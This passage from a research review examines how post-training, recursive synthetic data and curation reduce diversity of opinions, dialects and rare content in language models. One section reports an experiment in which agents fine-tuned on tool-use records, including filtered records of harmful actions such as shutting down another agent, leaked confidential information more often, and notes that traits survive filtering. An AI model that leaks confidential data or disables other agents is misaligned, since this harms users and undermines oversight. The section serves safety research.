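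The loss attributed to each stage also depends on the order of training. DPO removed 23 points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line, where SFT had left less to remove. If the Think line had gone through DPO before SFT, DPO might have accounted for much more of the loss.

RL-Zero skipped SFT and kept most of its diversity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning either. Its rewards covered skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, and its training had no KL penalty. It also changed the model less. The RL-Zero versions solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

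This dependence on earlier training may explain a disagreement in the literature. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it, based partly on tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Olmo 3's Instruct line fits that finding, with 93% of the base model's diversity remaining after SFT and 45% after DPO. The Think line does not, with only 34% remaining after SFT. Liu's conclusion and its opposite can both be right for models with different SFT data.

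### Preferences already present in the base model

Pretraining is a third possible cause. *The One-Word Census* took models saved after each stage of training and gave them 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", asking each one 20 times. It then measured how often these models gave the most common answer among the 105 models in its main survey.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
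|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT was the largest step in all three, but part of that step is only the model learning to answer at all. To avoid counting that part, the census compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For the largest Olmo model, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the common answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

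Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion from a test of metaphors. They prompted base models, which had not gone through assistant training, with "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got varied completions. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and Olmo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85%.

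They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples and added one chosen metaphor for each of five topics. If the model already favoured the chosen metaphor, it made up 48–92% of the model's metaphors on that topic after fine-tuning. If the metaphor had ranked sixth, the range was 1–12%. The model did not pick up strange food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker claim, because the model learned a strange metaphor for time when the training data repeated it five to seven times. A large synthetic dataset could easily repeat a phrase the teacher model overuses more often than that. The experiments were also limited to small datasets, five topics and one base model for fine-tuning.

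In the census, "serendipity" may be a new favourite. The largest Olmo base model never chose it in 199 answers to "pick a word". After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. In the part of the SFT data that teaches tool use, an imaginary random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, but it suggests how synthetic data can introduce an answer that later preference tuning makes rarer.

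### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two datasets, WildChat or Alpaca, and regularly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The SFT data largely determined the result. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but made supportive replies 15 points more likely. These shifts match the datasets, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

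Preference tuning on two popular datasets then had much less effect, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually expressed similar views and differed more in style. The formula predicts little change in that case because the views receive almost the same reward.

To test this, they created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite views. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, still changed almost nothing, probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to the reference model. A lower penalty allowed larger changes.

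So a developer cannot assume that preference tuning does not change a model's opinions, and an evaluator should check whether the chosen and rejected replies differ on the view that disappeared. However, the study averaged positions over each topic, so its results do not show how much variety remained on each question. A model that always supports one policy and always opposes another can have the same average as a model that is divided on both. Both SFT datasets also consist largely of replies written by models, so the study lacks a comparison with human answers.

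### A crossed experiment

The missing comparison needs four versions of a model. Two receive SFT on human answers and two on synthetic answers, and one of each pair also goes through preference tuning. A developer could run the experiment as follows:

1. Choose one base model and a set of prompts with known human answers, including the rare ones that matter.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the human answers. Use it to write synthetic answers to the same prompts, with the same number per prompt and similar lengths.
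3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the synthetic answers.
4. Apply the same preference tuning to a copy of each model, with pairs that people wrote and judged.
5. Test all four versions on the same held-out prompts, with the same sampling settings.
6. Repeat the synthetic training for several generations. Each synthetic version starts again from the base model and trains on the latest output of its own line. The human-data versions stay as controls.
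7. Run everything several times with different random seeds, because resampling may remove an answer in one run and keep it in another.

The next table gives invented figures for the share of answers that express a view held by 20% of people. The odds of the view are the share of answers that express it divided by the share that do not. In this example, each round of synthetic training halves these odds, and each round of preference tuning divides them by three.

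| Version | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data, no preference tuning | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Human data, preference tuning | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Synthetic data, no preference tuning | 11.1% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Synthetic data, preference tuning | 4.0% | 0.69% | 0.12% |
| Interaction | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The interaction measures whether preference tuning does more damage when the data is synthetic. It is the ratio of the odds with preference tuning to the odds without it on synthetic data, divided by the same ratio on human data. In generation 1, preference tuning cuts the odds from 1/8 to 1/24 on synthetic data and from 1/4 to 1/12 on human data. Both ratios are 1/3, so the interaction is 1 and the two causes act independently.

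Odds suit this calculation because the preference-tuning formula multiplies them. Subtracting percentages would be misleading. In generation 1, synthetic data alone lowers the view's share by 8.9 points and preference tuning alone lowers it by 12.3. Adding these gives a loss of 21.2 points, more than the 20% the view started with.

By generation 3, the odds in the last version have fallen from 1/4 to 1/864, a factor of 216. Synthetic training accounts for a factor of 8 and a single round of preference tuning for a factor of 3. The remaining factor of 9 is the interaction between the two. Preference-tuned models wrote the training data for generations 2 and 3, so those generations picked up the earlier losses during SFT, before their own preference tuning.

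The developer could test that explanation by running one more version, saving the model before preference tuning in each generation and using that copy to write the next dataset. In the example, the view's share in generation 3 would then be 1.0% instead of 0.12%, and the interaction would return to 1. If a real experiment still gave a value below 1, preference tuning would be doing extra damage to models trained on synthetic data. A value above 1 would mean that the two causes overlap, as they may have done in the Think line, where little diversity remained for DPO to remove after SFT.

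The experiment needs large test samples, since an evaluator would have to collect about 2,600 answers to expect three examples of a view that appears in 0.12% of answers. It also cannot remove synthetic text from the base model's pretraining data. All four versions share that text, so it does not bias the comparison, but the human-data version may already express a narrower range of views than the public. To study the effect of the number of teachers, a developer can add versions trained on synthetic data from two, five or ten models.

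The two causes are harder to separate when a model learns from its own selected or prompted answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies one such method. The method's training data is synthetic, but how the developer selects or prompts for answers can act like a reward. An experiment on these methods should vary the selection rule separately from the source of the text.

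### When only the finished model is available

Outsiders usually have only the finished model and no record of its training stages. They can measure the loss and check whether the model can still produce the missing answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, rather than one answer at a time. On creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity that ordinary prompts give, and a recovery of 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

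A simpler prompt may be enough. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2% with the version that includes probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% against 92.4%.

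As with steered answers, a minority answer that such a prompt brings back has survived training, but this does not identify what caused the loss. Either preference tuning or SFT on a narrow set of synthetic replies could have suppressed the answer, because both leave much of what the model learned in pretraining intact. Jang and colleagues trace their models' failure to sample requested distributions to post-training for instruction following, and show that the failure is visible in the token probabilities. Those probabilities help measure the problem, but they do not show whether SFT or preference tuning caused it.

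If the prompt does not recover the answer, a loss in the training data is more likely but not certain. The developer may instead have trained the model to refuse the topic, or the base model may never have known the answer.

Evaluators can learn more if the developer has also released the base model. Suppose the base model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the finished model gives them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. The ratio between any two answers has roughly been squared, which fits uniform sharpening. Typicality bias and low-temperature synthetic data would explain this equally well. A finished split of 30/65/5 would rule out uniform sharpening as the only cause, because the second answer has overtaken the first. Something in training must have favoured that answer specifically, such as a reward or repeated examples in the SFT data.

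An evaluator who has access only to the finished model should report the size of the loss and whether a prompt can reverse it, without attributing it to a cause. The most useful additional evidence would be results from the same test on the model after SFT but before preference tuning, and a statement of who or what wrote the data for each stage. A developer could publish both without releasing the model's weights.

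## Testing whether filtered and curated synthetic data keeps values diverse

The crossed experiment trains models on every synthetic answer, but developers usually filter synthetic data first. A model generates candidate examples, a verifier (a program, model or person) decides which to keep, and the next model trains on those. Filtering can stop average error from rising, but it can also remove views and rare cases that the verifier scores poorly.

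### Why filtering works for mathematics and code

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its usual answer was within 1% of the correct one on 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that close on 60% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close on only 19%. Selecting answers by the model's own probabilities therefore missed most of the good answers it could produce.

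A program can check the synthetic examples because it can calculate the eigenvalues directly. The researchers trained new models on synthetic examples with and without this check. Without it, training on even 10 million examples, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a worse model than the model that generated them. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled.

An imperfect verifier can be enough. Let φ be the chance that it keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that the next model learns the right rule if the generator's error rate is below

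p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the opposite rule if the error rate is above it. At p*, the kept data contains equal numbers of right and wrong examples. Suppose a generator is wrong 80% of the time, and the verifier keeps every correct example and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 examples it keeps 20 right and 8 wrong, and training succeeds. If it keeps 30% of the wrong ones, 24 wrong examples outnumber the 20 right ones, and training fails.

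Li, Sun and Deng (2026) explain why proof checkers and software tests help in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Let X be the task, Zₜ the model after t rounds, and I the information two things share. If a model trains only on its own output, I(X; Zₜ₊₁) can't exceed I(X; Zₜ), because processing data cannot add information about its source. An outside signal S raises the limit to I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ), where the second term is the information about X that S adds to what the model already contains. This is only an upper limit, so an outside signal makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it.

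A curated dataset can raise a model's average score in mathematics but help less than a larger dataset on the hardest questions. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) collects published results for one 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model averaged 56.7% after training on 1,000 selected examples and 53.3% after training on the full pool of 59,000 they came from. On the hardest questions, it scored 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. The examples came from different collections, so this is not a controlled comparison.

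### What replaces the correct answer

No program can check whether a city should expand car-free streets. For questions like this, developers use other verifiers, such as users who pick their favourite reply, a reward model, or a judge model that applies written principles.

Li, Sun and Deng argue that such verifiers can work if they stay fixed while the model changes. They describe a judge model that had to infer what a user wanted and decide whether replies complied. When they repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgements, it accepted fewer of the same replies each time and eventually rejected almost all of them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found a similar drift in statistical methods that use labels to choose a model's input variables. If labels generated by earlier models led a method to drop a relevant variable, later fitting on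 the remaining variables could not fully make up for the loss.

A fixed verifier may still be a poor one, even if it is a stronger model than the generator. In a news-summary experiment, Feng and colleagues used Llama 3 to select summaries written by Llama 2. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful for training as random ones and less useful than Llama 2's own selections.

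The real data that a verifier relies on also affects diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations such as hospitals that cannot pool their records, so each verifier has access to only a small, biased part of the real data. These verifiers kept synthetic examples that resembled the local records and removed content that was rare locally but important overall, which accelerated the loss of diversity. Filtering with a reward model trained on raters from one country could plausibly remove opinions that are rare there but common elsewhere.

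### Selection by preference

Image generators often show a user four pictures and let the user enlarge one. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which later models can train on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this process mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the current model generates K candidates and a curator picks one, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model trains only on the picks.

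They proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r)/e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. The average stops rising only when the variance is zero, which means that every output earns the same reward. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that each model learns the distribution of picks exactly.

Several answers can remain when the variance in reward is zero if they tie for the highest reward, and they keep their original proportions. Two opposing views can therefore both survive, but only if curators like them equally, because any lasting preference for one eventually removes the other.

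Suppose 60% of a model's answers favour more car-free streets and 40% oppose them. Curators see two answers at a time, and when the answers differ, they choose the favourable one 60% of the time. If p is the favourable share, a pair contains two favourable answers with probability p² and one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The next model's favourable share is

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

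The table shows what happens to the opposing view, including when the developer adds fresh human answers with the original 60/40 split.

| Generation | Curated output only | 10% fresh human data | 50% fresh human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 28.9% | 35.9% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 24.2% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 18.4% | 35.4% |
| Long run | 0% | 15.9% | 35.4% |

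A more representative panel of curators would not stop the opposing view from declining. Even if the panel matched the public exactly, with 60% in favour and 40% opposed, the curators would repeat the same vote in every generation on answers that earlier votes had already skewed.

Under Ferbach and colleagues' choice rule, the opposing view declines faster when there are more candidates. With very many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of the favourable view by 1.5, and the opposing view falls to 1.1% after ten rounds. In this case, t rounds give the same result as preference tuning with β = 1/t in the formula given earlier.

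Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, added differences in taste between curators. Without human or other reference data, the models still converged to the outputs with the highest average utility, so the curators' disagreement did not carry over to the output. They also proved that, when curators choose among K candidates, training settles at a single stable distribution if reference data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, which is half for two candidates and three-quarters for four. That condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the table, 10% human data is enough to stop the decline, although at a much lower share.

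Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward didn't target a particular class, but the class shares still became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

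The confidence result matters for opinions because developers may hope to avoid bias by checking only coherence or accuracy. Suppose 40% of replies express a minority view, and a coherence check passes 80% of those replies and 90% of the replies that express the majority view. If nothing else changes, the minority's share falls to 17% in ten generations.

Real data also gives less protection when curators are malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not defend an image generator against malicious curation.

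### Where a biased verifier leads

A verifier can also accept or reject examples one at a time instead of choosing a favourite. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this method with linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. The verifier has an estimate of the true line, which they call its knowledge centre, and rejects synthetic points that lie too far from that estimate. The verifier's bias is the distance between its knowledge centre and the true line.

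One round of filtering reduces random error but adds some of the verifier's bias. The new model improves on the old one if the bias is small and enough synthetic examples pass. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's centre, as long as the number of verified examples per round keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change where the model converges. The proof uses synthetic inputs arranged along fixed perpendicular directions, though Yi and colleagues also saw the pattern with random inputs.

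For example, suppose the public's average position on some scale is 50, a model starts at 42, and the verifier's centre is 55. Each round removes a fifth of the distance between the model and the centre. After four rounds the model is at 49.7, very close to the public's average. After ten it is at 53.6, and it continues towards 55. A developer who stopped testing after the fourth round would conclude that the verifier had no harmful bias.

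Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 135 million parameters on news summaries for 15 rounds. In each round, they kept the 12.5% of synthetic summaries that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain. But this verifier relied on a human-written summary of every article, and new opinion questions have no human answers to compare against.

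The theory also assumes there is one correct set of parameters. When applied to opinions, it can describe a shift in the average position but not how many people's views disappear. Ferbach and colleagues' model describes that loss better.

### Several models with different curators

If different groups curate different models, each model might keep a different view. Diversity would then fall within each model but remain across models, as long as the models don't train heavily on one another's output.

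*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studied two models that exchange synthetic data. In one experiment, both models generated CIFAR-10 images, with one model's images curated for warm colours and the other's for cool colours. Each model's training data was half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images per round to the warm-colour model's data, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%.

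The extra curation increased the warm model's reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but could reduce it when the share was higher. At higher shares, the added data included many images from the other model, which had the opposite preference, so more curation also increased that model's influence. When the two models depended strongly on each other, neither ended up producing images that scored highly under its own rule.

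In their theory, the pair of models settles at a stable point if there is enough real data. At that point, more curation is guaranteed to help only if the curated data pushes the model in a direction close enough to the one that raises its reward. A weak push in the right direction can have the opposite effect after passing through the other model and back.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a developer cannot predict the effect of curation from its own curators' choices alone, since web data may also reflect the choices of other companies' users. The study measured average reward, so it doesn't show how many kinds of image remained.

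A test can also miss the effect if it uses the wrong inputs. In a second experiment, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's scores barely changed on its own task but improved on the other task's inputs.

### Traits that survive filtering

A verifier that checks each example separately can also miss a trait spread thinly across many examples. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools. Some records included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed every harmful action from a second version of the data, and other versions were harmless from the start.

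Dixit then placed each model in a fictional scenario 1,000 times and recorded how often it leaked confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
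| Harmful actions included | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Part of the increase comes from fine-tuning on tool use, since even records that never contained harmful actions raised the rate. But records that had harmful actions removed raised it much more. Dixit calls this phantom transfer and suggests that the request for harmful behaviour affected the whole record, perhaps through the choice or order of tools. The experiment does not identify which feature carried the trait.

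The finding needs replication with other models and scenarios, because Dixit used one base model and one prompt per scenario. A separate set of tests found no scheming in any version of the model. Scores on standard safety benchmarks got worse by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they would not have revealed which dataset caused the most leaks.

Filtering worked better on knowledge about biological weapons than on Dixit's trait, but opinions may behave more like the trait. Dixit cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model, prompted to hold a sentiment, passed it to students from other model families even after another model had paraphrased the whole dataset. A developer who balances the opinions stated in synthetic data may therefore still pass on the teacher's leanings through replies on other subjects.

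### Selecting for diversity

A developer can also make diversity part of the selection rule, most simply with a quota. If 60% of people favour car-free streets and 40% oppose them, the developer keeps favourable and opposing replies in the same proportion. The shares then stay fixed, as long as the model still writes enough opposing replies and the labels are correct.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues in effect set a quota for each digit. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier judged most realistic. Without separate selection for each digit, the digits easiest to draw would have dominated the training data. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the final model scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all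 60,000 real images. But the verifier still rejected unusual forms of each digit more often, which Yi and colleagues give as one reason the model stopped improving.

A quota for opinions would have the same weakness. Suppose a third of the people who oppose car-free streets give a reason related to disability, and the verifier passes replies with that reason half as often as other opposing replies. After five generations, the quota still keeps the opposing view at 40% of the answers, but only 1.5% of opposing replies give that reason.

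Developers can also change how many answers each curator sees. Suppose that 40% of curators always choose an opposing answer if they see one, and the other 60% always choose a favourable one if they see one. If each curator sees two answers, the opposing view declines exactly as in the earlier table, because many pairs contain no opposing answer. If each sees four, the view's share settles at about 32%. A view that has become rare recovers if the number of answers shown times the share of curators who hold the view is greater than 1. A view held by 3% of curators would therefore need at least 34 answers per choice to recover.

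This works only if curators are consistent. If the 60/40 split comes from people who all lean slightly the same way and choose partly at random, showing them more answers speeds up the loss of diversity. Zhao and colleagues' model draws a separate random taste for each answer, so it does not represent a curator who always prefers one view. Its prediction may therefore be too pessimistic for a public with firm opinions.

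The case for diversity-preserving curation therefore rests on images and calculations, not on experiments with surveyed opinions.

### A test protocol

A test that uses surveyed opinions should compare filtered output with both unfiltered output and human data. It should also include views and rare cases that the verifier never scores, because a verifier can work well on the content its designers had in mind and still cause other content to be lost.

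1. Choose questions with surveyed human answers, and collect human replies that argue for each position. Add rare cases with known good answers, such as unusual emergencies.
2. Set aside some of these questions and cases. Leave them out of all the training data, and do not use them to train the verifier, write its instructions or set its pass mark.
3. Test the verifier before training anything. Give it human replies of similar quality for each remaining view, and compare the pass rates.
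4. Train three versions of one base model on the same prompts and the same number of examples. One uses human answers, one uses a random sample of model output, and one uses output that passed the verifier. A fourth version can add quotas.
5. Repeat the synthetic runs for at least five generations with several random seeds. Keep the verifier fixed, and record its pass rate for each view in every generation.
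6. Measure default and steered answers on both the scored and the held-out questions, and count each rare view directly.

The random sample matters because filtering also reduces the amount of data. If the unfiltered run had ten times as many examples, its rare views might survive for that reason alone. The verifier's score should not count as a result, since the training data was selected to raise it.

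The effect is much easier to detect after several generations. In the car-free streets example, one round of curation lowers the opposing view's share from 40% to 35.2%. An evaluator would need about 1,600 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the fifth generation, about 70 answers from each would be enough.

The next table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

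| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the filtered run loses a view | The verifier passes replies with that view less often |
| Both synthetic runs lose it, but the human-data run keeps it | The generator rarely produces the view, or sampling removed it |
| All three runs lose it | The cause is in the base model or the shared training method |
| The filtered run keeps views on scored questions but loses them on held-out ones | The selected data carries a trait that the verifier does not measure |
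| The quota run keeps each position but gives fewer reasons for it | The verifier favours typical replies within each position |
| Average quality rises but held-out rare cases get worse | The verifier selects for common cases |

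## Auditing low-resource languages, dialects and minority groups

Under recursive training, models are likely to lose rare content in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, before they lose it in languages with more text. The same applies to dialects and minority groups. A benchmark that pools all of a model's answers can miss a loss confined to one language or group.

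### The same share in a large and a small corpus

Suppose three languages each have 200 rare forms, such as regional words or old verb endings, and each form appears in three of every 10,000 sentences. The smallest corpus has 10,000 sentences and therefore three copies of each form. The other two have 30 and 3,000 copies. Under replacement, with every generation as large as the original corpus, the resampling formula given earlier predicts how many of the 200 forms disappear:

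| Generations | 10,000 sentences | 100,000 sentences | 10 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 119 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest language loses more than half of its rare forms, but it makes up only 0.1% of the sentences, so a score weighted by amount of text would hardly change.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) argues that a dialect's rare words and constructions are often what make it distinctive. A model that lost them could still write fluently, but in something close to the standard language.

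### The case that small communities lose first

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that recursive training will affect low-resource communities first and most severely. This is a position paper that draws mainly on other researchers' results. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. One of the paper's best points is that this estimate assumes as much text as the web holds, and many languages have far less.

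Jarvis and colleagues also expect the synthetic share to rise faster in small languages. AI tools make text easy for anyone to produce, while writing and collecting human text still takes money and infrastructure. The same amount of synthetic text also makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. If a language with 10 million human-written pages and one with 10,000 each gain 10,000 machine-translated pages, the synthetic share is 0.1% in the first and 50% in the second.

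Filters could make this worse by mistaking unusual human language for synthetic text. Suppose dialect makes up 2% of a corpus, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of the dialect text and 1% of the rest. Deleting the flagged text lowers the dialect's share only to 1.8%, but the deleted passages may well be those with the most dialect features. Jarvis and colleagues cite a related case, in which the makers of a large web corpus discarded any text containing one of about 400 offensive words. This also removed text by minority groups who had reclaimed some of those words.

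Tokenisation, the splitting of text into the pieces that a model reads and writes, may also matter. A tokeniser built mostly on English tends to break words from other languages into more pieces. If a model gets each piece right 98% of the time, it gets a five-piece word right only about 90% of the time. Languages such as Turkish and Swahili build long words from many parts, so they have many rare word forms. However, tokenisers can often split words into those parts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

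Jarvis and colleagues made only one measurement, and they call the result preliminary. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score sentences in several languages. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian. When the researchers added a few thousand generated sentences per language, all the distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap. Swedish and Polish moved the most, although both have much more online text than Albanian, so the result does not show that the smallest languages are affected most. The researchers also measured a change in the data, not what a retrained model would lose.

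| Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer copies of each rare form | Proofs for simple models, and experiments with small models |
| Faster growth in the synthetic share | Reasoning about the cost of human and synthetic text |
| Filters that remove unusual human text | The word-list case, and studies of unreliable detectors |
| Poor tokenisation | Effects on ordinary performance in low-resource languages |
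| Faster loss inside a multilingual model | The preliminary GPT-2 measurement |

Jarvis and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to drop a whole language as it might drop an unpopular opinion, because users usually choose a language by writing in it. Dialects are less protected, because someone who writes in standard English rarely asks for a reply in a regional variety.

### Machine translation on the web

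Live in the Future's *52% of English Web Content Is AI-Generated* claims that machine translation is overwhelming human text in some 6,500 languages with little online presence, but its headline figure is for English. The analytics firm Graphite classified 51.7% of sampled English articles as AI-generated in May 2025, up from 2.2% in January 2020. More than a year later, Visokay and colleagues estimated the share for the web at about 24%. The two sampled different kinds of page, but the gap is wide enough to justify caution about any figure for a language in which detectors have been tested less.

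Machine translation can bring useful information into a small language, but the topics come from texts in other languages. A translation system may also repeat one common word where human writers would use several, which has the same effect as sharpening.

An auditor can directly estimate the share of pages in a language that are machine-translated by asking fluent speakers to identify them in a random sample. With 300 pages, the estimate would have a margin of error of at most about six percentage points, not counting the speakers' mistakes. Wikipedia is easier to study because every article has a public edit history, and edits made with its built-in translation tool carry a tag. The tag alone isn't enough, because editors may have thoroughly corrected the tagged translations or pasted in machine translations from elsewhere.

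### Recursive experiments that track groups

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each only on the previous one's output. To count the groups, they labelled 1,000 images from each generation using classifiers trained on the original data.

| Dataset | Groups | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of faces | Gender | 5–10 | The minority group fell to 0% |
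| FairFace, photographs of faces | Race and age | 5–10 | Images deteriorated, but group shares stayed balanced |
| ColoredSVHN, house numbers | Artificial colours | 40 | The majority group in one class made up about 60% |
| ColoredMNIST, handwritten digits | Artificial colours | 40 | One class dominated, with both groups about equal |

Recursive training therefore does not always erase the smaller group. The handwritten digits converged on a shape like an 8, which could appear in either colour. The FairFace result is harder to interpret, because a classifier that must assign a group to every image can produce balanced counts even when the faces are badly degraded. These chains were close to a worst case, and the decline was much slower when Wyllie and colleagues made half of the training data real.

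*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* provides evidence from text, though only for English and gender. It started with 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions and trained a model with half a billion parameters for five generations. In one run, where each synthetic biography began with 30 tokens of a real one, a score for the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The errors followed existing stereotypes, as the model became increasingly better at recognising female nurses than male nurses, and male professors than female professors.

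In a second run, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap rose to 18.8 by the second generation but returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, overall accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test was no better than guessing. The smaller gap was therefore not a recovery, since a gap can also close when results for the better-served group get worse.

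No published experiment appears to follow a general language model in a low-resource language or dialect over several generations. The closest work is on back-translation, in which a model learns to translate from its own translations in the other direction. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) reports that this often fails when the model starts out weak in the languages. Some models learn to copy the input, which makes a perfect round trip without translating anything. Others produce the same output whatever the input. The researchers avoided both failures by making about 2% of the training data random pairs of sentences from the two languages. This taught the model which language to write in.

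Korean has far more text than most languages, but *KORMo* (2025) reports that performance in both Korean and English fell abruptly in the second stage of one training run. The developers suspect the cause was relying on a single Qwen3 model for all the synthetic Korean text, along with too narrow a range of source texts and prompts. This was one round of training on another model's output, so it provides little evidence about how losses build up over repeated rounds.

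The dialect text that models generate can also be repetitive before any recursive training begins. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) had models continue each of 100 conversation segments 50 times. Self-BLEU, which measures shared n-grams and is higher for more repetitive text, averaged between 0.71 and 0.84. Some overlap was inevitable because all 50 attempts continued the same conversation. But a Gemini model repeated itself more with reasoning on than off, and seemed to use fewer dialect features.

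### Opinion gaps between countries and languages

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with people in 66 countries and regions. They asked the models to state percentages for 144 questions from the World Values Survey and measured the match with the Wasserstein agreement score described earlier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

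The amount of text in a country's language does not fully explain these scores. DeepSeek-R1 handles Chinese well, but its answers did not match opinion in China especially closely. Its score for Mongolia was surprisingly high, and the researchers thought this might reflect indirect information from regional media. But the average distribution of human answers matched Mongolian opinion even more closely than the model did, so the high score may only mean that opinion in Mongolia is close to that average.

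Changing the language of the prompt improved agreement in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The table gives the averages across the eight models for two countries.

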